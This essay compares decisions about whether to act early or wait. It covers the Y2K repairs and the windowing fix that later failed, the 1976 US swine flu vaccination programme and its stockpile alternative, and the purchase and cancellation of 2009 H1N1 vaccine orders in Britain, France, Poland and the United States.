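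Few large organisations chose to wait, even if waiting was often the better policy. Quiggin attributes this to lopsided blame. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for the savings if all went well and might face a lawsuit if anything broke, whereas one who recommended repairing everything could present a quiet new year as proof of success. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, and he recalls that the recommended checks extended to its microwave ovens. Politicians who delayed buying COVID-19 vaccines had the opposite incentive, because they feared blame for paying too early, but in both cases the fear of blame had little to do with the value of waiting.

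### Faults caught in testing, and one that nobody noticed

Thomas's case for the repairs rests on the faults that engineers found. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting normal operation, and the computers shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering and fire detection. BP's oil exploration business told its consultants that finding one error had justified its entire programme.

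Thomas took some of these stories from newspapers and websites and heard others from his own consultants, so they are weaker evidence than an audit would be. They also suggest that some repairs could wait more safely than others. A reactor that shuts itself down has failed safely, and engineers could have reset it on the day, though the plant would have lost some electricity output. The crew of a ship that loses its steering may not have time to repair it.

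Visa limited the damage while the repairs went on. About 10% of the machines that read its cards could not handle expiry dates after 1999. Visa first asked its member banks to stop issuing cards with those dates, then threatened monthly fines for banks that had not fixed their machines.

Fix on failure also depends on somebody noticing the failure. PathLAN, a computer system used in nine British hospitals, had worked properly for a decade. From January 2000 it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women being screened for Down's syndrome. The risk of the condition rises with the mother's age, so more than 150 women received wrong results, which looked like any other results. Some women who belonged in the high-risk group were told they needed no further tests. Nobody found the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies born with Down's syndrome.

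By then it was too late to give the women back the choice they had lost. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against fix on failure, but it also counts against the repair programme, which missed the fault even though Britain had spent heavily on Y2K. Quiggin would have exempted critical systems from his policy, and this one may well have qualified. But a program that has worked well for ten years, and whose errors look like normal output, is easy to leave off a list of critical systems.

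Hurried repairs also caused damage. Thomas attributes the Pentagon's loss of satellite intelligence at the new year to a mistaken Y2K fix, which stopped all processing for two and a half hours and left very little data for several days. An Australian utility that had replaced its systems could no longer issue accurate bills or collect payments. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. Repairs made in the last months left less time for testing, and the price per line does not include the risk of a faulty repair.

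### Why everyone could not have waited

Late starters did as well as early starters and paid less, but this doesn't show that everyone should have started late. Early starters had paid for the tools and test results that made a late start cheap, and late starters also ran software that suppliers had corrected for earlier customers. If everyone had waited until 1999, much of that work would not have been done, and organisations worldwide would have been competing for the same programmers.

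According to the Center, the early starters were also the organisations that depended most on technology and could not risk a "wait and see" approach. AT&T had about 3,000 programs of its own to check, with 350 million lines of code, according to RCR Wireless' *Telecom Industry's Y2K Challenge Among the Biggest*. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, said in an interview published by the Co-Intelligence Institute that organisations like this could not have done the work at the last minute. The major banks had needed several years, so if they had waited, they would have had too little time left, however cheap the tools became.

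Quiggin had two answers to the claim that late starters benefited from early starters' work. One was that if safety really depended on checking huge numbers of individual devices, one country's checks could not have protected another. This is only partly right, because two factories that own the same model of controller can share a test result. And once early starters had found that serious faults were confined to a few kinds of equipment, everyone else knew where to look. Such findings helped much less with programs that a company had written for itself.

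His other argument, that Australia could have benefited from American work as Italy did, is harder to dismiss. Somebody had to go first, but not every country had to. Waiting for better tools and lists of faulty equipment would probably have been sensible for an Australian school or small firm in 1998, but it would have been reckless for a large bank with millions of lines of its own code. National totals, such as the A$12 billion that Australia spent, combine both kinds of organisation, so they can't show how much was wasted.

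Many organisations took a middle course and repaired critical systems first. The US government named 43 high-impact programmes, including food stamps, Medicare and weather forecasting, and made a lead agency responsible for each. The Center considered this ordering one of the main lessons of Y2K, since in the end it mattered that services continued, not that every minor bug was fixed. Quiggin agreed about the critical systems. The disagreement is over whether organisations should also have repaired the rest before the deadline. The argument for stopping became much stronger in late 1999, when tests showed how few chips would fail.

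### Windowing

Many organisations that were short of time chose windowing, in which a programmer picks a pivot year, say 20. The program then places two-digit years below 20 in the 2000s and those from 20 to 99 in the 1900s.

For example, a licence might run from March 1998 to March 2003. The program treats 98 as 1998 because it is above the pivot, and 03 as 2003 because it is below. Subtracting gives the correct term of five years, whereas the original program would have calculated 3 − 98 and got −95. If the owner then renews the licence until March 2020, the program treats 20 as 1920 because it is not below the pivot, and calculates that the licence expired 78 years before it was issued.

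Windowing was attractive because nobody had to convert any data. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999), a column by the software executive Mark Buchner, says the routine might be only three lines long. The hard part was finding every place in a program that needed it. Connected systems also had to use the same pivot. If one system used 20 and another used 50, a year stored as 35 would mean 1935 in the first and 2035 in the second. A sliding window has no fixed end date because it moves forward with the current date, but many programmers used a fixed pivot.

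Windowing with a fixed pivot deferred the full repair, and whether that was sensible depended on what the owner did next. Buchner suggested living with the fix if the system was short-lived or unimportant, and otherwise converting the dates properly later or replacing the system. Dorobek (1999), in *Windowing could make Y2K linger*, found some American officials preparing for that later work. The Department of Agriculture kept a database of which systems had a windowed fix and what years each window covered. These records amounted to a written trigger for further work, which the department's Y2K office was responsible for monitoring.

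Others assumed that they would replace their systems before the window closed. Don Arnold, of the contractor Wang Federal Systems, pointed out that people had once used the same argument to dismiss Y2K itself. A congressional staff member warned that Congress would be wary of paying for further date repairs long after the new year, so the later work had a deadline but no guaranteed funding.

### The failures of 2020

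A pivot of 20 runs out on 1 January 2020, and several systems failed at about that time. The best-documented case is Splunk, a program that companies use to search the records their computers produce. Splunk's customer notice, *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020*, explains that the program recognised two-digit years only if they began with 9, 0 or 1, so it could handle only 1990 to 2019. An unpatched copy would put wrong dates on new records from 1 January. Customers could not correct those dates afterwards and had to install the patch and load the data again.

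The patch added years beginning with 2, which moves the limit to the end of 2029. Splunk had a similar fault in its handling of Unix time, which counts the seconds since the start of 1970. The program recognised counts only up to 1,599,999,999, which clocks reached on 13 September 2020. The patch in the notice added another 100 million seconds, enough to last until November 2023. Splunk's programmers wrote it after 2000, as *the millennium bug*, a post on Physics Forums, points out, so it was not an expired Y2K repair. They had used the same kind of shortcut as earlier programmers, but no longer needed it to save space.

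New York City's parking meters are a more doubtful case. About 14,000 meters stopped accepting cards at the start of 2020, and workers had to visit and reconfigure each one. Washington, Austin, Las Vegas and dozens of other American cities had the same problem. The city's transport department said the software had an "established end date" of 1 January 2020 that the supplier had never updated, according to CBS New York's *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards*. The manufacturer, Flowbird, blamed an anti-fraud setting, in a statement included in NYC DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020).

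These two accounts are compatible, since an anti-fraud setting can have an end date, and neither mentions a pivot year. The security writer Paul Ducklin, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, also doubted that this was a Y2K fault, but his reason was mistaken. He argued that a century error would have appeared on New Year's Day, whereas the meters failed on 2 January, but the city and Flowbird both dated the first failures to 1 January. His doubt may still be justified.

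Nobody has good figures on how many systems still depended on expired windows. An estimate that circulated in 2020 held that 80% of the computers repaired in 1999 had used windowing, but the surrounding evidence is too thin to support it. *Y2K20?* (Mott) relied on a tweet saying that a "non-trivial number" of systems were failing and that a 20-year window had been a common repair. *So we don't live in a vacuum?* (Ericson, 2000), a mailing list post, passed on a lower count from the time, in which 56% of software packages used windowing, or 66% including those that combined it with expanded dates. Ericson had not checked the list, and it covered packages on sale, so it is weak evidence about the programs that companies had written for themselves.

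### The 2038 problem

The next widely known date fault comes from Unix time. Many older systems store it as a 32-bit count of seconds that can be positive or negative and has a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that maximum on 19 January 2038. A second later it will become a large negative number, which these systems will read as a date in December 1901.

In 2000, the Senate committee did not expect pervasive problems in 2038. It argued that the 2038 fault was a limitation of particular systems, whereas two-digit years had been a habit of the whole industry. It also thought the publicity about Y2K had made future programmers much less likely to be caught out, though Splunk's experience in 2020 is a reason to doubt this.

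Repairs were still going on around the start of 2025. A programmer of embedded systems, commenting on Quiggin's anniversary essay, described two ways of modifying 32-bit devices. One is to give up negative numbers, which doubles the positive range and moves the failure from 2038 to 2106. The other is to store the time as a 64-bit number, which postpones the failure for about 290 billion years. The first repair resembles windowing because it leaves a later generation to fix the problem before a new deadline.

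At the end of 2026, about eleven years remain before the 2038 date limit, which should be plenty for software that its owner can update over the internet. Equipment is more difficult, because a controller installed today with a working life of fifteen years will still be in use in 2038. Some programs have to deal with the limit much earlier. Any program that calculates the final payment on a new thirty-year mortgage has needed dates beyond it since 2008.

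## Decision records from the 1976 swine flu vaccine programme

Unlike Y2K, a flu pandemic has no date known in advance. In March 1976 the US government decided to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu virus that had killed one soldier and made about a dozen others ill. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

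Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977, wanted to learn from the episode and asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to reconstruct it. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), draws on official files and interviews with most of the main participants. They tried to collect at least three accounts of each meeting.

### Fort Dix

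In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. Most had Victoria flu, the ordinary strain that winter. On 4 February one sick recruit left his bed for a night march, collapsed and died, according to the study's *Swine Flu Chronology January 1976—March 1977*. Eight days later the CDC's laboratory identified swine flu in samples from him and three others.

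Scientists believed that a virus similar to the swine flu virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity to the swine flu virus. Its surface proteins also differed from those of the flu then in circulation, and experts assumed that such a change always led to a pandemic, as it had in 1957 and 1968. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus from one another. But by early March, investigators had checked the rest of New Jersey, other Army camps and reports from abroad, and had found no spread between people anywhere else.

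CDC's outside vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number aloud. They agreed that companies should make a vaccine and that CDC should plan how to give it. They did not settle whether making the vaccine should automatically lead to vaccinating people.

### The memo and the eggs

CDC's director, David Sencer, settled it in a nine-page memo, finished on 13 March, which offered four options:

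1. Do nothing beyond the usual flu precautions.
2. Buy vaccine for the 58 million people who already had federal health benefits, and encourage everyone else to get it through normal channels. This would cost up to $40 million.
3. Buy vaccine for everyone and have state health departments give it, for $190 million.
4. Buy vaccine for everyone and use private doctors as well as the states, for about $134 million.

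Sencer recommended the fourth of his four options, which meant vaccinating 213 million people in three months. Neustadt and Fineberg think he wrote the other three for his readers to reject.

He also told them that they had to decide at once. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar, who managed the programme at CDC, recall that the industry normally slaughtered its roosters at that point and could not then have resumed production for several months. That left about two weeks to place an order.

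Officials described the threat as more certain at each level of government. The advisers had put the chance at 2–20%, but Sencer's memo called it a "strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans that year. On 24 March President Ford met a group of scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. He then asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child", and signed the funding into law on 15 April.

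The memo is a more reliable record than anyone's memory of it. Sencer and Millar wrote in 2006 that CDC's presentation had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but the second fact listed in the memo is that a related virus killed 450,000 Americans in that pandemic. They also misremember the four options and place the recommended one second.

### Forty million vaccinations

CDC hoped to start vaccinating in July. In June, trials showed that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fevers. Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine they had made. Congress was reluctant to help until a mysterious disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days it seemed the disease might be swine flu. It was Legionnaires' disease, but by the time CDC ruled out flu, support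 had grown for a bill making the federal government the defendant in any claim of injury from the vaccine. Congress passed it in August.

Vaccination began on 1 October. By 16 December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. In November a Minnesota doctor had reported a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome in a vaccinated patient. More reports followed, and CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states. By January 1977 it estimated that vaccination multiplied the risk of the syndrome by eleven, to about 1 in 105,000, and put the risk of death at about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would cause roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

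The government suspended the programme on 16 December, partly because it could not tell people about a risk it had not yet measured. Mass vaccination never resumed. Investigators found only a few human cases of swine flu that season and traced most of them to pigs. Sencer and Millar argue that if the virus had been spreading, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed the small risk. They are probably right, but their argument is also a reason to wait for signs of spread before vaccinating anyone.

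### Two decisions with one deadline

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for treating the production of the vaccine and its use as a single decision. The egg supply set a deadline only for production. Nobody could be vaccinated before July, so the government had at least three months to watch the virus before it had to decide whether to use the vaccine.

Officials had reasons for deciding everything at once. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no point in making a busy president decide twice. Another official had warned Sencer that it would look bad if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

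The problem with making a single decision became clear in July, when Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then, most specialists felt that the odds were falling week by week. But because the probability was described as unknown, there was no estimate to lower. Nobody had said in March what evidence would change the plan either, so five months without an outbreak did not change it.

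By 2 August the manufacturers had about 125 million doses in bulk, and the insurance dispute had given the government an unplanned pause. The government had accidentally acquired most of a stockpile, but it had no trigger for starting vaccination.

### The stockpile alternative

A *New York Times* reporter who was at the meeting on 10 March remembers Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, asking at what point CDC would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. In April, Alexander wrote to Sencer that the country should make the vaccine and plan how to give it, but use it only after another outbreak. Martin Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist whose laboratory had first noticed the strange virus, made a similar argument on national television. Sabin, who had stood beside Ford at the announcement,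 came to agree in May.

CDC's staff studied the proposal that month. It would have worked like this:

1. The companies make the vaccine in the spring, in time to use the eggs.
2. Elderly and chronically ill people receive a combined swine and Victoria vaccine in the autumn, as already planned. The states store the other 160 million doses, which would probably keep for at least three years.
3. Key staff train and then go on standby.
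4. If swine flu reappears in humans, vaccination begins. (Neustadt and Fineberg later suggested a stricter trigger, a second outbreak of a size fixed in advance.)
5. The states spend two to four weeks hiring and training more people, and send the vaccine out to clinics in the meantime. Teams with 4,000 jet injectors, which fire vaccine through the skin without a needle, then need 40 working days, or about seven six-day weeks.

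The whole response would take at least 9 to 11 weeks from the trigger. CDC estimated that waiting a year would cost an extra $7–8 million, about 6% of the budget in Sencer's memo. Waiting would also have saved little, since the vaccine accounted for $100 million. Alexander's reason for waiting was medical. He told Neustadt and Fineberg, "If you don't need to give it, don't," because he thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies.

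### Could a stored vaccine have won the race?

Sencer answered that flu would spread faster than anyone could hand out the vaccine. His staff compared their 9 to 11 weeks with the timing of the 1957 and 1968 pandemics, allowing two weeks for immunity to develop after an injection. The table gives the timings. The staff did not work out a limit for the peak, so the last figure is based on their two-week allowance.

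| Stage of the pandemic in the United States | Weeks after first finding the virus, 1957 | Weeks after first finding the virus, 1968 | Weeks available to finish vaccinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First civilian outbreak | 3 | 7 | 1–5 |
| Outbreaks in a third of the states | 10 | 12 | 8–10 |
| Peak | 14 | 15 | 12–13 |

A stockpile could not have prevented the first outbreaks and would probably have been slightly too late for the second stage. CDC concluded that vaccinating everyone in advance was the only acceptable option. When Sabin argued for a stockpile at a meeting in June, most advisers sided with Sencer. Salk said it was better to store the doses in people than in warehouses.

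But by the same timings, a state that needed 11 weeks would have finished a week before the limit for the peak, and people vaccinated early would have been protected well before then. CDC's figures were minimums, and the agency warned that many states might need longer. Stored vaccine might still have come in time to save many lives, even though Sencer was right that it could not stop a pandemic from taking hold.

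CDC may also have overestimated the time needed. In the *Field Trials* chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg point out that its estimate assumed no clinic would open on a Sunday and that many workers would have to be hired and trained after the alarm. Sunday clinics would save about a week. If the workers had trained in advance, like Army reservists, the only other delay would be the week or two needed to deliver the vaccine. The total would then be about seven or eight weeks, fast enough for the second stage.

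The vaccination rates that autumn are evidence against the stockpile plan, which needed 24 million injections a week. The real programme peaked at 6.4 million in the second week of November and had fallen to 2.3 million a month later. Even at the peak rate, 160 million injections would take 25 weeks. People would presumably have been more willing to get vaccinated during a pandemic, and one state commissioner claimed that he could have vaccinated his whole state in six weeks, though he never had to try. CDC had also left out the time needed to confirm a new outbreak.

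The slow pace is also a problem for Sencer's plan, since vaccinating 213 million people in three months would have taken about 16 million injections a week. The plan did still protect 40 million people before the winter peak, whereas a stockpile would have left most of them unvaccinated until an alarm was raised.

### Whether it was right to overreact

Sencer and Millar hold that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. The odds the advisers had in mind in March make this easier to defend than the programme's reputation suggests. Suppose that a pandemic would kill 33,000 Americans, the figure Sencer's memo gives for 1968–69, and that vaccinating everyone in advance would prevent 70% of those deaths. Suppose also that stockpiling the vaccine would prevent only half as many, because some people would be injected too late. If the pandemic came, vaccinating in advance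 would then save about 11,500 more lives than stockpiling. Whether or not it came, vaccinating everyone would cause about 107 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome, at the rate CDC later estimated. Counting only deaths, vaccinating in advance is better if the chance of a pandemic exceeds about 0.9%, and the advisers' lowest private guess was 2%.

This calculation leaves out about 2,000 cases of paralysis, most of them not fatal, and any loss of public trust in vaccines. It also depends on the guess about the stockpile. If late vaccination saved 90% as many people, the threshold would rise to about 4.6%.

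The first injections came in October, after nearly eight months without another outbreak, so the odds that mattered were the odds of a pandemic as they stood then, not in March. Those odds may well have been below 1%, but nobody can say, because the officials who refused to put a number on the risk in March did not put one on it later. Their failure to do so seems to me the most damaging fact in the record for Sencer's side, and this criticism does not depend on knowing that the pandemic never came.

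### What one case can prove

The government could have decided to make the vaccine and left the decision to give it until later. According to the files, Alexander raised this option before Sencer wrote his memo, and CDC's staff costed it before the first injection. The egg deadline applied to making the vaccine, not to giving it. A critic therefore doesn't need hindsight to say that the government should have made the two decisions separately.

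The files do not show whether a stockpile would have worked, because there was no second outbreak to trigger its use. Neustadt and Fineberg believe that a more cautious plan would have served the country well even if there had been a second outbreak, but their study does not test this. A single scare also cannot show how often a new virus in an Army camp turns into a pandemic.

The interviews call for more caution than the documents because they took place after the programme had become notorious, when people who had kept quiet had good reason to remember having doubts. One expert who met Ford on 24 March said he later regretted not telling the president to hold off until the threat was real. He may have felt strongly about this at the time, or only afterwards. Califano was not neutral either, since he commissioned the study in the same month that he announced he was replacing Sencer. Sencer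 and Millar were defending their own work.

Comparisons with other countries show little about the risks of waiting. Britain vaccinated only high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile, and it had no swine flu pandemic either. Waiting therefore did little harm in a year when the virus disappeared. Judging the harm when a virus spreads requires evidence from a year like 2009, when a pandemic was under way months before any vaccine was ready.

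## Outbreak data and contract reviews of the 2009 H1N1 vaccine

In 2009 a swine flu virus spread around the world. Manufacturers produced a vaccine in under six months, about as fast as they could, but it became available in the United States just as the epidemic was peaking there. By the new year, governments that had ordered tens of millions of doses were trying to cancel them.

### Why the vaccine had to wait for the virus

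A flu vaccine prepares the body to recognise the surface proteins of particular strains, so it may do little against a strain with different ones. *Obstacles to pH1N1 Vaccine Availability* (Halabi, 2015) reports that American scientists soon checked whether the seasonal vaccine would work against the new virus, using stored blood taken before and after earlier vaccinations. The children's samples showed no antibodies against the virus, and the adults' showed only a slight increase after vaccination.

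Nobody could have made the right vaccine earlier, because nobody knew which strain was coming, and most planners expected H5N1. Production can start only once a laboratory has isolated the pandemic strain, and it then takes four to six months, according to Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, an independent review commissioned by the UK's four governments. In 2009 the work went like this:

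1. Laboratories isolated the virus. They published its gene sequence on 27 April and had sent samples to manufacturers by 8 May.
2. They adapted it to grow. Most companies grow flu virus in hens' eggs, where a virus fresh from a patient usually does badly, so laboratories crossed it with a strain that grows well.
3. Companies grew it in bulk. The first vaccine strains yielded only a third to a half as much as good seasonal ones, according to the manufacturers' own account, Abelin, Colegate and colleagues (2011), in *Lessons from pandemic influenza A(H1N1)*.
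4. Companies and reference laboratories prepared the materials for measuring a batch's strength, and tested the vaccine in people.
5. Regulators licensed it. The United States approved several vaccines in mid-September, and GSK's received European approval on 29 September.
6. Governments began vaccinating, the United States in early October and Britain on 21 October. France received its first 1.1 million doses on 9 October, as GSK told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Each person then needed about two more weeks to develop immunity.

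European regulators had already shortened the fifth step. Since 2004 they had let companies seek approval for a "mock-up" vaccine, made in the same way as a pandemic vaccine but with another strain that people had never encountered. When the pandemic strain appeared, the company could substitute it without restarting the approval process. This staging worked, but nobody could do the second and third steps in advance.

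When American vaccination began, companies had delivered only 25–50% of the doses officials had projected. The World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated in July 2009 that manufacturers worldwide could make 4.9 billion doses of pandemic vaccine a year, but a yearly total is a poor guide to the first month's supply.

### Vaccine at the peak of the epidemic

By 24 October, the end of the peak week in the United States, about 11 million people had received a dose. Immunity takes two weeks to develop, so only the 3 million vaccinated by 10 October had enough time to develop it. More than 800,000 of those 3 million were children under ten, who needed a second dose. That leaves about 2 million people, or 0.7% of the population, who could have been fully protected at the peak.

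Some states fared worse than the country as a whole. Ten received their first shipments after their epidemics had peaked, four during the week of the peak and another ten a week before it. In nearly half the states, the epidemic was declining before the vaccine could have protected anyone. Until the vaccine could protect people, doctors had to rely on antiviral drugs, and health officials on hygiene and keeping people apart.

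CDC's own researchers estimated what the programme achieved. Borse, Shrestha and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus, United States, 2009–2010*, divided the population into eight groups by age, pregnancy, health and contact with patients or babies. For each group and week, they multiplied four numbers:

- the number of doses given
- the chance that a recipient had not already caught the virus
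- the chance of catching it and falling ill later in the season
- the vaccine's effectiveness, which they took to be 62%, or 43% for people over 65.

The third number was slightly too low at first because it came from an epidemic that vaccination had already made smaller. So they added the prevented cases back, recalculated with the higher risk, and repeated this until the results matched the actual epidemic.

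Vaccination prevented an estimated 700,000–1,500,000 cases, 4,000–10,000 hospital admissions and 200–500 deaths. CDC put the pandemic's total at 61 million cases and 12,500 deaths, so the numbers prevented were equal to roughly 2% of the cases and 2.5% of the deaths. It took about 281,000 doses to prevent one death, or 65,000 among pregnant women.

They then changed one feature of the programme at a time:

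| Change to the programme | Increase in cases prevented |
|---|---|
| It starts one week earlier | 27% |
| It starts two weeks earlier | 59% |
| It starts eight weeks earlier | 306% |
| The vaccine is 85% effective instead of 62% (55% instead of 43% for people over 65) | 38% |
| Each group receives doses in proportion to its size | 14% |

Starting vaccination two weeks earlier would have helped more than a much better vaccine, and far more than changing which groups were vaccinated first. But even if it had started eight weeks earlier, the programme would have prevented only 4.2 million cases, about 7% of the total. Only 27% of Americans received the vaccine, over six months, so an earlier start would still have left most people unprotected.

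These estimates may be too low because they leave out the protection vaccinated people give others. The estimate for an earlier start, however, assumes that people would have sought vaccination just as readily in August, when fewer of them knew anyone who was ill. Lone Simonsen, an epidemiologist who was not involved in the study, told CIDRAP News (*CDC*, 2013) that its main results were probably about right. She thought the study was too optimistic about how soon healthy adults could get the vaccine, and noted that the only wave in the southern states had peaked in September.

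### Reserving a place in the queue

Five companies control about 80% of the flu vaccine market, so a country that waits for a pandemic before ordering may find that others have already bought the whole supply. To guard against this, a country can sign an advance purchase agreement before the vaccine exists. The company reserves part of its production, and the order takes effect when an agreed event occurs. *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* (Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi, 2022) explains that these contracts work by moving risk from the seller to the buyer. The company can invest in production knowing that it will be paid, but the buyer may end up paying for doses it no longer needs.

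Britain signed two such agreements in July 2007, with GSK and Baxter. The companies used different technologies, which made it less likely that both would fail. The agreements reserved capacity and let the government order anything from 30 million doses to 132 million, enough for two per person.

The trigger was less well designed. The agreements would take effect when WHO declared a full pandemic (Phase 6). WHO's phases measured how widely a virus had spread, not how ill it made people, so even a mild pandemic would trigger the contracts. Britain also had no control over the date of the declaration. In May its scientific advisers recommended ordering as early as possible, and ministers opened negotiations for extra vaccine to cover the gap. WHO declared the pandemic on 11 June, before the talks had finished.

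Ministers decided in a hurry how much vaccine to buy. On 11 May they agreed to immediately buy enough for 45% of the population, and the rest if WHO declared a pandemic. On 17 June they confirmed they wanted enough for everyone. Hine found that ministers made the first decision before officials had set out all the options. The scientific advice on coverage dated from October 2007 and concerned a stockpile of bird flu vaccine. Officials had not asked behavioural scientists how many people would accept an injection. Hine did not criticise the decision, because the virus might have become severe.

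### Countries without a reservation

Sixteen European Union countries had advance purchase agreements in 2009, and Thornton and colleagues conclude that they served their mostly rich buyers well. The agreements also left too little capacity for everyone else. When WHO asked manufacturers to reserve 10% of production for United Nations agencies to buy, many replied that their existing contracts prevented it.

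A factory's location also affected access to vaccine. Australia told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting any vaccine. Canada had chosen a domestic supplier because it feared that foreign governments would block exports. Mexico, which had the first large outbreak, had "a terrifically difficult time" getting vaccine, in Halabi's words.

Donations came late because nobody had drafted the contracts for them in advance. GSK and Sanofi had offered WHO 110 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, and they agreed to supply vaccine against the new virus instead and to raise the total to 150 million doses. GSK did not sign its agreement with WHO until 10 November, and it donated just over 24 million doses. Sanofi announced its donation in June and signed in December. Donor governments needed agreements too. Britain signed on 28 May 2010, eight months after promising to help. Much of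 the delay was over who would pay if the vaccine injured someone. WHO could have settled such terms years earlier, as rich countries had done for their own supplies.

### Cancelling the orders

Most governments had ordered two doses per person. Trials then showed that one was enough for most people, which halved the need, and many people did not want even one because the disease was mild. Britain gave the vaccine to people at high risk, health workers and young children. In January 2010 its advisers recommended against extending the programme to other healthy people. The British government had therefore separated the decision to buy vaccine from the decision to use it, which the American government failed to do in 1976. It still had to deal with the orders it had placed.

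A break clause in a British government contract usually lets the buyer cancel further deliveries if it pays the supplier's reasonable costs. Neither of the 2007 agreements had one. When Britain placed its order in 2009, Baxter accepted a break clause but GSK refused.

| Buyer and seller | Doses ordered | Doses taken | How the buyer got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, from Baxter | 36 million | 9.2 million | Used the break clause |
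| Britain, from GSK | 90 million | 34.8 million | Negotiated a settlement in April 2010 |
| France, from four companies | 94 million | 44 million | Cancelled the rest, mostly without agreement, and paid €48 million |

Britain took about a quarter of its Baxter order and nearly two-fifths of its GSK order, according to The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*. The difference between those shares is smaller than the contracts alone would suggest. However, the GSK settlement may have cost more than the dose counts indicate. It evidently covered more than cancelling doses, since Andy Burnham, then health secretary, said it also kept Britain ready for a bird flu pandemic, according to Pharmafile. Hine could not judge whether Britain had paid good prices for its vaccine.

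France was in a weaker position because its existing contracts with Sanofi and Novartis could not supply enough vaccine, and GSK, the only company offering 50 million doses, had not answered a French tender in 2005. Rolande Ruellan, of the national audit court, told a parliamentary committee in October 2010 that France had ordered 94 million doses for €712 million in the summer of 2009 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 12*, 2010). It had not negotiated the price, and it had accepted contracts with no conditions or right to renegotiate. Companies had warned that they would not guarantee supply after a certain date, and every government feared ordering too late.

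France cancelled 50 million doses anyway, mostly by simply telling the companies, none of which challenged the cancellations in time. The €48 million in compensation was about €0.96 per cancelled dose, or 13% of the roughly €7.60 that France paid per delivered dose.

Waiting to cancel was probably a costlier mistake than the missing clause. The European Medicines Agency had said on 20 November that one dose would be enough, but France did not act until early January, and the companies kept producing vaccine until then. France paid €382 million for vaccine, including the compensation, and used about 6 million of its 44 million doses. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *H1N1 la gestion Bachelot épinglée par la Cour des comptes* reports that the audit court put the cost of the whole campaign at €662.6 million, or about €110 per dose used.

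### Poland's refusal to buy

Poland also meant to buy vaccine at first. In September 2009 its health ministry was negotiating for four million doses, enough for two million people (Isler, *Poland gearing for flu season*, 2009). But the manufacturers would not accept liability for side effects, the same problem that had held up the American programme in 1976. By December the health minister, Ewa Kopacz, was refusing to order vaccine until they accepted liability (PRI, *Poland's internal swine flu fight*, 2009).

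Poland spent nothing on vaccine, and by mid-January it had recorded 145 deaths from the virus. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, described the refusal to buy it as an act of courage. In The Hindu's *Poland refuses H1N1 vaccines* (2010), the Oxford immunologist Andrew McMichael attributed Poland's outcome to the mildness of the virus.

Poland recorded about 4 deaths per million people, and Britain about 5 per million at nearly the same date. This does not show that the vaccine was useless, because Polish doctors had trouble getting patients tested, and in November a government expert was still attributing deaths to seasonal flu when the pandemic strain made up more than 90% of the flu laboratories were detecting. The American results are a better guide to what Poland lost. At one death prevented per 281,000 doses, four million doses would have prevented about 14 deaths, and perhaps several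 times as many if pregnant women and others at high risk had received them first.

By December it was fairly clear that the disease was mild, which was a good reason to buy little. But the government mainly argued that companies had not tested the vaccine enough. This concern had some basis, since researchers later linked one of GSK's pandemic vaccines to an increased risk of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. But nobody knew of that link in 2009, and WHO had found no unusual side effects among more than 150 million vaccinated people.

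The refusal was risky because Poland had no vaccine reserved in case the virus became more dangerous. Manufacturers had promised much of their early production to other countries, so Poland would probably have had to wait. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC13, Janusz Kochanowski, the country's civil rights ombudsman, said he feared the government's luck would encourage it to ignore future epidemics too.

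### Too slow to start and too hard to stop

The American programme had too little vaccine in October and too much by the spring. Companies had supplied 125 million doses by February 2010, but Americans had used only 90 million by the end of May. Solving one problem would not have solved the other. Even with a perfect break clause in the contracts, the vaccine would have reached ten states after the peak. A faster vaccine would have saved more lives, but governments that ordered two doses per person would still have had far too many doses.

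Ordering more vaccine during a shortage can add to a later surplus. When vaccine yields were low in 2009, Britain ordered another 30 million doses from GSK to cover any shortfall. The order could not make the vaccine virus grow faster, and it added to the doses that Britain later had to get out of buying.

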